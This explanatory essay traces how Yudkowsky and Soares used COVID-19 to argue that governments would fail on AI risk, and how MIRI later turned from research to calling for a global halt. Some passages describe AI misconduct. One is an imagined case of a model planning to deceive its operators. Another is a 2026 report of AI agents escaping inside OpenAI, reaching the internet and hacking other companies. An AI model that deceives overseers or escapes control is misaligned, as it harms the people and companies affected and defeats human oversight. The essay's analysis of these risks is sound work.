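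A participant from Britain had the opposite experience, and came away from the pandemic feeling that policy was neglected and easy to influence. Their only disappointment was that more people had not tried. Neither report is conclusive. Britain did not ban gain-of-function research either, and advocates may find it easy to get a meeting, or a paragraph in a strategy, without changing what a government does. But Soares generalised from what he had seen, mostly in one country, and someone doing similar work elsewhere had a different experience.

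### A disaster with a culprit

All of this assumes that COVID-19 is a fair model of a warning shot from AI. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that it isn't, in response to the writer David Chapman. Chapman claimed, roughly, that governments had learned to ignore pandemics after millions of deaths and would learn to ignore AI disasters too. According to a comment on the piece, Yudkowsky had retweeted Chapman's claim.

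The post's author prefers the comparison with Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partially melted down in 1979. No deaths were conclusively linked to the accident, yet regulators afterwards made new reactors too expensive to build. The author argues that a pandemic looks like an act of nature and leaves the public with only dull institutional failures to be angry about, whereas a reactor has an owner. If the press could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to punish it, and AI research would nearly shut down.

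Three Mile Island probably had less effect than this suggests, because American orders for reactors had collapsed several years earlier, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Still, blame plainly affects how governments respond, and the lack of proof that a laboratory was responsible for COVID-19 can explain why they did so little about virology afterward.

One commenter doubted that an AI disaster would have a clear culprit either. In their example, a nuclear warhead explodes in a city and experts disagree about whether the cause was an AI, human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later the evidence points to an AI, but the explosion is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was. Others thought governments might react strongly and badly. Congress could accidentally outlaw some of the more promising safety research, or the work could move abroad. The post's author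 partly agrees, and expects something like the American response to 11 September, with new agencies, larger budgets and "a war in the wrong country."

Another contributor defined a warning shot as any event in which people believe AI caused great destruction, and thought one might either delay AGI or bring it closer. In this contributor's view, a warning shot would turn failure into success only if civilization was already near success. Several readers added that governments may be the wrong group to focus on, since a disaster could also persuade AI researchers and companies to take safety more seriously. Soares's evidence about biology policy has little bearing on how researchers and companies would respond.

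### What became of the test

The United States had restricted gain-of-function research once before, with a moratorium in 2014. The discovery of an older accident apparently contributed to that decision. Econlib quotes the science reporter Donald McNeil on the H1N1 flu involved, which appeared in eastern Russia in 1977 and killed thousands of people a year until 2009. Its genes at first matched those of a strain from 1950, which could only have happened if someone had kept the virus in a freezer. Scientists suspect a vaccine experiment that went wrong.

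In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories exposed their own staff to anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room, and the CDC disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 earlier in the year. No one fell ill. In response, the White House paused new funding that October for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The government acted within months of a few embarrassing mistakes with an obvious culprit, which fits the comparison with Three Mile Island rather well.

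The pause was weaker than a ban because it applied only to federal money and officials let some projects continue, including coronavirus work by Ralph Baric in North Carolina. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review. One commenter expected the same evasion with AI, where a company could describe its AGI project as a narrower tool.

After COVID-19 the government took much longer to act. Florida banned the research in 2023, although little of it took place there. In 2024 the Biden administration issued stricter federal rules, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before they took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, suspended such funding at home until officials had written a new policy, and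 set a penalty for violators of up to five years without federal grants. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the new policy.

No international rule bans gain-of-function research. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids weapons but permits peaceful work on pathogens, and it has no inspectors. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025 covers laboratory safety only in general terms.

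Soares asked for a global ban or something as good, and governments have failed by that standard. The comment under "Death With Dignity" asked only for a ban, but an order about federal grants, which the next president can revoke, isn't a ban. Still, the United States, which pays for much of the world's virology, stopped funding these experiments, at least for a time, so "approximately nothing" is no longer a fair description of its response.

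It happened in a way Soares had partly considered. Jay Bhattacharya, an outspoken critic of official COVID policy in 2020, was running the NIH by 2025 and supported the order. Critics of the research had risen to senior positions, as in the second of Soares's two hopes, though they were not effective altruists and it took about four years instead of twenty. Many of their supporters were angry at scientists, whom they blamed for the pandemic. That anger did not advance the other half of what Soares wanted, and in August 2025 the same administration cancelled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had arrived fastest in 2020.

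For AGI, the US government's delay may matter more than its clumsiness. It took five years to act against a small field that depended largely on federal grants. The contributor who doubted warning shots thought the most useful one would come twenty to forty years before AGI, and did not expect there to be that much time.

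## What the 2022 essays say, and how MIRI turned from research to policy

Writers who discuss Yudkowsky's argument from COVID-19 usually cite two of his 2022 essays, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" and "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities." He doesn't mention the pandemic in the main text of either. In both, he makes claims about how the people in charge would handle AGI, but he supports them with imagined scenes at AI companies and the spread of computer chips, neither of which depends on the pandemic.

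### The governance claims in the two essays

In "Death With Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky imagines a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who inspects the inner workings of a new model and warns that it may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a model that wouldn't deceive them. The managers decide to continue because the warning isn't certain and rival projects are close behind.

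Yudkowsky grants that these managers have sensible reasons. In his account, if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. His 2017 book describes this kind of bad equilibrium.

He comes closer to the COVID argument when he writes that scared people "do not suddenly become more reasonable" and that no sharp shock will make them start deciding well. He offers no evidence for this here. Six months later, in his essay on warning shots, Soares offered the pandemic as evidence for much the same view. The lockdowns of March 2020 again fit Yudkowsky's view poorly, although few people would call all of those decisions careful.

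"AGI Ruin," from 5 June 2022, lists 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In item 4, Yudkowsky argues that humanity can't simply decide not to build it. Powerful chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

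In item 4, he takes it for granted that governments won't bring about such a halt, so he looks for a "pivotal act," one large action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example is an aligned AGI that burns all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show how powerful such a system would have to be. Nobody would need an AGI to stop dangerous projects if governments could do so by treaty. His low opinion of governments therefore matters to the essay, but he neither states it as a premise nor defends it.

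In items 42 and 43 he says that there is no plan. He argues that a world that was going to survive would have written one decades ago, and that half the people who went into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. This is mostly a complaint about researchers and AI companies. In item 38 he says that people in AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that the field can't recognise real progress. He made a similar criticism of scientific journals in his 2017 book.

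Most of the list is technical, including all of items 10 to 36. In one item, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans invented contraception, so training an AI hard on a goal doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal in new conditions. This problem would be just as hard under a government that had handled COVID-19 perfectly, and the COVID argument isn't evidence for or against the technical claims. A better government could give researchers more time, but Yudkowsky thinks that getting alignment right on the first dangerous attempt would be a terrible challenge even with no deadline.

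### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky wrote "Death With Dignity" partly for readers who had lost their motivation. He says that when survival looks nearly impossible, doubling the chance seems only to take it "from 0% to 0%." He suggests they aim for dignity instead, which he measures in log odds of human survival.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 1 percent chance of survival is odds of 1:99, and a 2 percent chance is odds of 2:98, or 1:49. The odds roughly double, and a doubling is a gain of one bit in base-two logarithms. Going from 50 to 67 percent also gains about one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to about 2:1, even though the probability rises by 17 percentage points instead of one. Bits add up, so a gain of ten would raise a 1 percent chance to about 91 percent.

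Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so both measures rank plans with known chances in the same order. But using log odds changes how a tiny gain feels to someone who thinks the chance is close to zero. Yudkowsky didn't claim that one bit of log odds is equally valuable at every probability. He says he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent, because effort changes the probability most there.

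Yudkowsky also warns readers in the essay not to assume that something unlikely is true merely because their plan needs it to be. He says people who do this tend to do it repeatedly, until they are planning for a world very unlike the real one. He had made the same complaint to Ngo about people who imagined governments from a nicer political universe.

Some readers accepted the measure but disliked the name. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a forum user called landfish noted that a web search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. Landfish suggested "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from card games, where a losing player works out which unlikely draws could still win and plays as if one of them will come. In landfish's view, the strategy is the same and only the mood differs. A commenter objected that card players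 know what is in the deck, while someone who wrongly believes they have found the only way to save the world may do something reckless.

The title caused more confusion than the measure. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI later explained, in a post that Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed, that the essay honestly described Yudkowsky's views but that the title was an April Fool's joke. MIRI had no "death with dignity" strategy, had not given up, and did not require its staff to think in those terms. Nor did all its researchers share Yudkowsky's level of pessimism. When the colleague surveyed them in 2021, five answered, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 66 to 98 percent. Those estimates are still extremely high, so readers who took the joke as a sign of deep gloom at MIRI weren't far wrong. Three years after the essay, Kraus (2025) opened *The Case for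 AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a book review for the legal site Lawfare, with the joke.

### From failed research to a call for a shutdown

MIRI's real change of strategy had begun more than a year before the joke. Modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's numbers. From 2017, MIRI's main project was a mostly unpublished search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than these systems. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed," in that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong, but he thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

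COVID-19 comes up repeatedly in the 2020 update, but only as a practical matter. MIRI moved most of its operations to rural areas in March 2020 and adopted more remote work, and the cost pushed its spending slightly above $7.4 million, the top of its forecast. The update contains no lesson about how governments handled the virus. The pandemic may still have hastened the end of MIRI's 2017 research project by changing where people lived. According to the update, researchers who lived and worked together in quarantine groups found that they tested ideas and changed course faster, and their biggest change was to abandon that project.

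All three possibilities MIRI listed for its future at the time were research programmes. Its leaders had already seen the testing failure and the lockdowns, but neither had led them to add policy to the list. They spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting smaller projects and publishing their views, including the debate with Ngo. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee later called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

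On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME magazine. The signatories of an open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and he argued that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and lower the legal limit on computing power as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

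The TIME essay does not mention COVID-19. Yudkowsky said he had become willing to ask for a ban because friends told him that people outside the AI industry often respond to the risk of extinction by saying that perhaps nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope."

The next day he recorded an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why he had proposed something governments were unlikely to do. Yudkowsky said he had thought there was no popular support for a ban, and added, "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." Asked whether anyone in government had contacted him in a way that showed they understood the problem, he said no. He had conceded that he might have misjudged the public, but he had not changed his opinion of governments. He also told Patel he still expected everyone to die.

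After the lockdowns of 2020, this was at least the second time he had underestimated what ordinary people would accept.

### Policy comes first

MIRI made the change official in its January 2024 strategy update, which ranked policy and communications above research. MIRI's main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI said, they should at least build an "off switch," the legal and technical means to impose one later.

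One reason the update gives is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were better than some of the staff had expected, which left less time for alignment research. Another is that the public and policymakers reacted more sensibly to the idea of extinction than MIRI had predicted. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum that Senator Schumer opened by asking participants for their probability of doom, while other senators and their staff took notes. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarized the explanation by saying that the organization had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about an agreement between governments.

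The update does not discuss COVID-19, and it mentions pandemics only when quoting a 2023 statement in which the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of others compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the passage most relevant to the pandemic argument, MIRI wrote that groundwork laid now might become useful if a serious but survivable AI disaster alarmed policymakers. Soares, who had argued fifteen months earlier that such a disaster probably wouldn't change much, was among those thanked for comments. The two views are compatible if a disaster helps only when laws and plans are ready beforehand, but MIRI was now more open to the possibility that one would help.

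In a footnote, a MIRI staff member named Lisa disagreed with the new priorities. She argued that MIRI's greater strength was research, and that strong technical evidence would do more to persuade AI companies and government scientists than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She did not expect much success with regulation in the next one to three years.

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, May 2024) states the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late." *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a summary of MIRI's position co-written by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that governments could still avert catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response. It adds that AI had caught governments and voters "flat-footed."

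Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. MIRI presented it as an attempt to reach the widest possible audience. Yudkowsky was modest about what it might achieve, telling Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone had to describe what was happening and "then see how the world responds."

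Two months later MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It proposes limits on the scale of AI training and on some kinds of research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human.

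MIRI held to this position through 2026. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported on an article in The Hill in which MIRI urged the United States to lead a global halt. The same newsletter quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who told a forum in April that countries could cooperate on AI because they had already cooperated on nuclear weapons and "regarding working together on pandemics." The newsletter mentions pandemics only in this quotation, which MIRI introduced as a hopeful note. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had used COVID-19 to make the opposite point. MIRI has also begun to collect signs that governments might cooperate. Its memo updated in October compiles Chinese statements going back to 2017 that show a willingness to discuss the global governance of AI.

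Events at OpenAI that summer fit "Death With Dignity" better. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents got loose inside the company in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that things had been much worse than OpenAI had implied. In 2022 Yudkowsky had imagined managers hearing a clear warning and carrying on regardless. Slow disclosure is not quite the same, but it is close enough to count somewhat in his favour.

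### Why ask governments at all?

In 2021 Yudkowsky thought governments would most likely do nothing to prepare for AGI, and in 2023 he asked them for one of the most demanding agreements in history. These positions are compatible, because a plan can be the best one left and still be likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives alignment research a 10 percent chance of saving the world and a treaty 2 percent. If the research then stalls and its chance falls to 1 percent, the treaty becomes the better choice, even though this person thinks no better of governments than before.

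MIRI reasoned similarly. In its 2024 update, it wrote that policy seems "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knows of looks worse. Until recently, it had placed much more hope in a technical solution because the difficulties of a worldwide agreement had seemed so obvious. Measuring dignity in log odds of survival makes such a choice easier to accept, because a campaign that raises the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent counts as a full bit of dignity. Yudkowsky used the same language with Patel, saying that it seemed "to lack dignity to not even try."

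A ban is also easier for governments with poor judgment to carry out than supervision of AI development, because officials mainly have to find large clusters of chips instead of telling safe systems from dangerous ones. Yudkowsky has said that present-day civilization could not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its academic bureaucracy can't tell real progress from bogus progress. In TIME he considered an exception for AI that works only on biology, but said he would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters.

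Somewhat ironically, the ban would depend on the readiness to restrict new technologies that Ngo described in 2021 and Yudkowsky dismissed. Yudkowsky can answer that he was denying that governments would restrict AI without pressure, and that he is now applying that pressure.

The enforcement is harder to reconcile with his earlier views. Governments would have to keep tightening the limit for decades and perhaps attack a country that broke it. That goes well beyond the Cold War restraint he had given Ngo as his upper bound on cooperation. When MIRI began its campaign, advocates also had not won a ban on gain-of-function research, the easier test set under "Death With Dignity."

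Critics of the 2024 update objected that if civilization can't tell real alignment work from bogus, policymakers can't tell whether alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky says. A MIRI employee replied that officials can more easily see that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field fear they won't solve it in time. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't by itself justify a decades-long halt.

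A commenter on MIRI's update thought the institute had given up on research too early. The commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. If alignment is like that, a few failed programmes are little evidence of how hard it is, and MIRI's main reason for turning to governments is weaker than it looks.

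### How much COVID had to do with it

COVID-19 can hardly have caused MIRI's turn to policy, because Yudkowsky concluded from it that governments would fail. It may have delayed the turn by making policy look hopeless in 2021 and 2022. But MIRI had focused mainly on technical research before the pandemic too, and in 2024 it cited the obvious difficulty of getting a treaty to explain why it had not pursued one earlier.

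The pessimism is older as well. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Soares saw only a 5 percent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where important people in AI seemed cooperative and well informed. He later lost that hope, partly because the political situation got worse and partly because he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought. The colleague who told this story in 2022 did not mention COVID-19 and attributed the gloom of "Death With Dignity" to a gradual change over several years.

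Soares probably gave the pandemic more weight than Yudkowsky did, since his essay on warning shots depends on it. For Yudkowsky, it seems to have confirmed what he already believed and served mainly as an example to use against people who expected governments to respond well in a crisis. He left it out of his TIME article, though that may have been tact, since he was asking governments for help and had good reason not to remind them of their failures. Tact can't explain why the pandemic isn't among the 43 reasons for pessimism in "AGI Ruin," where he insulted nearly everyone in his own field.
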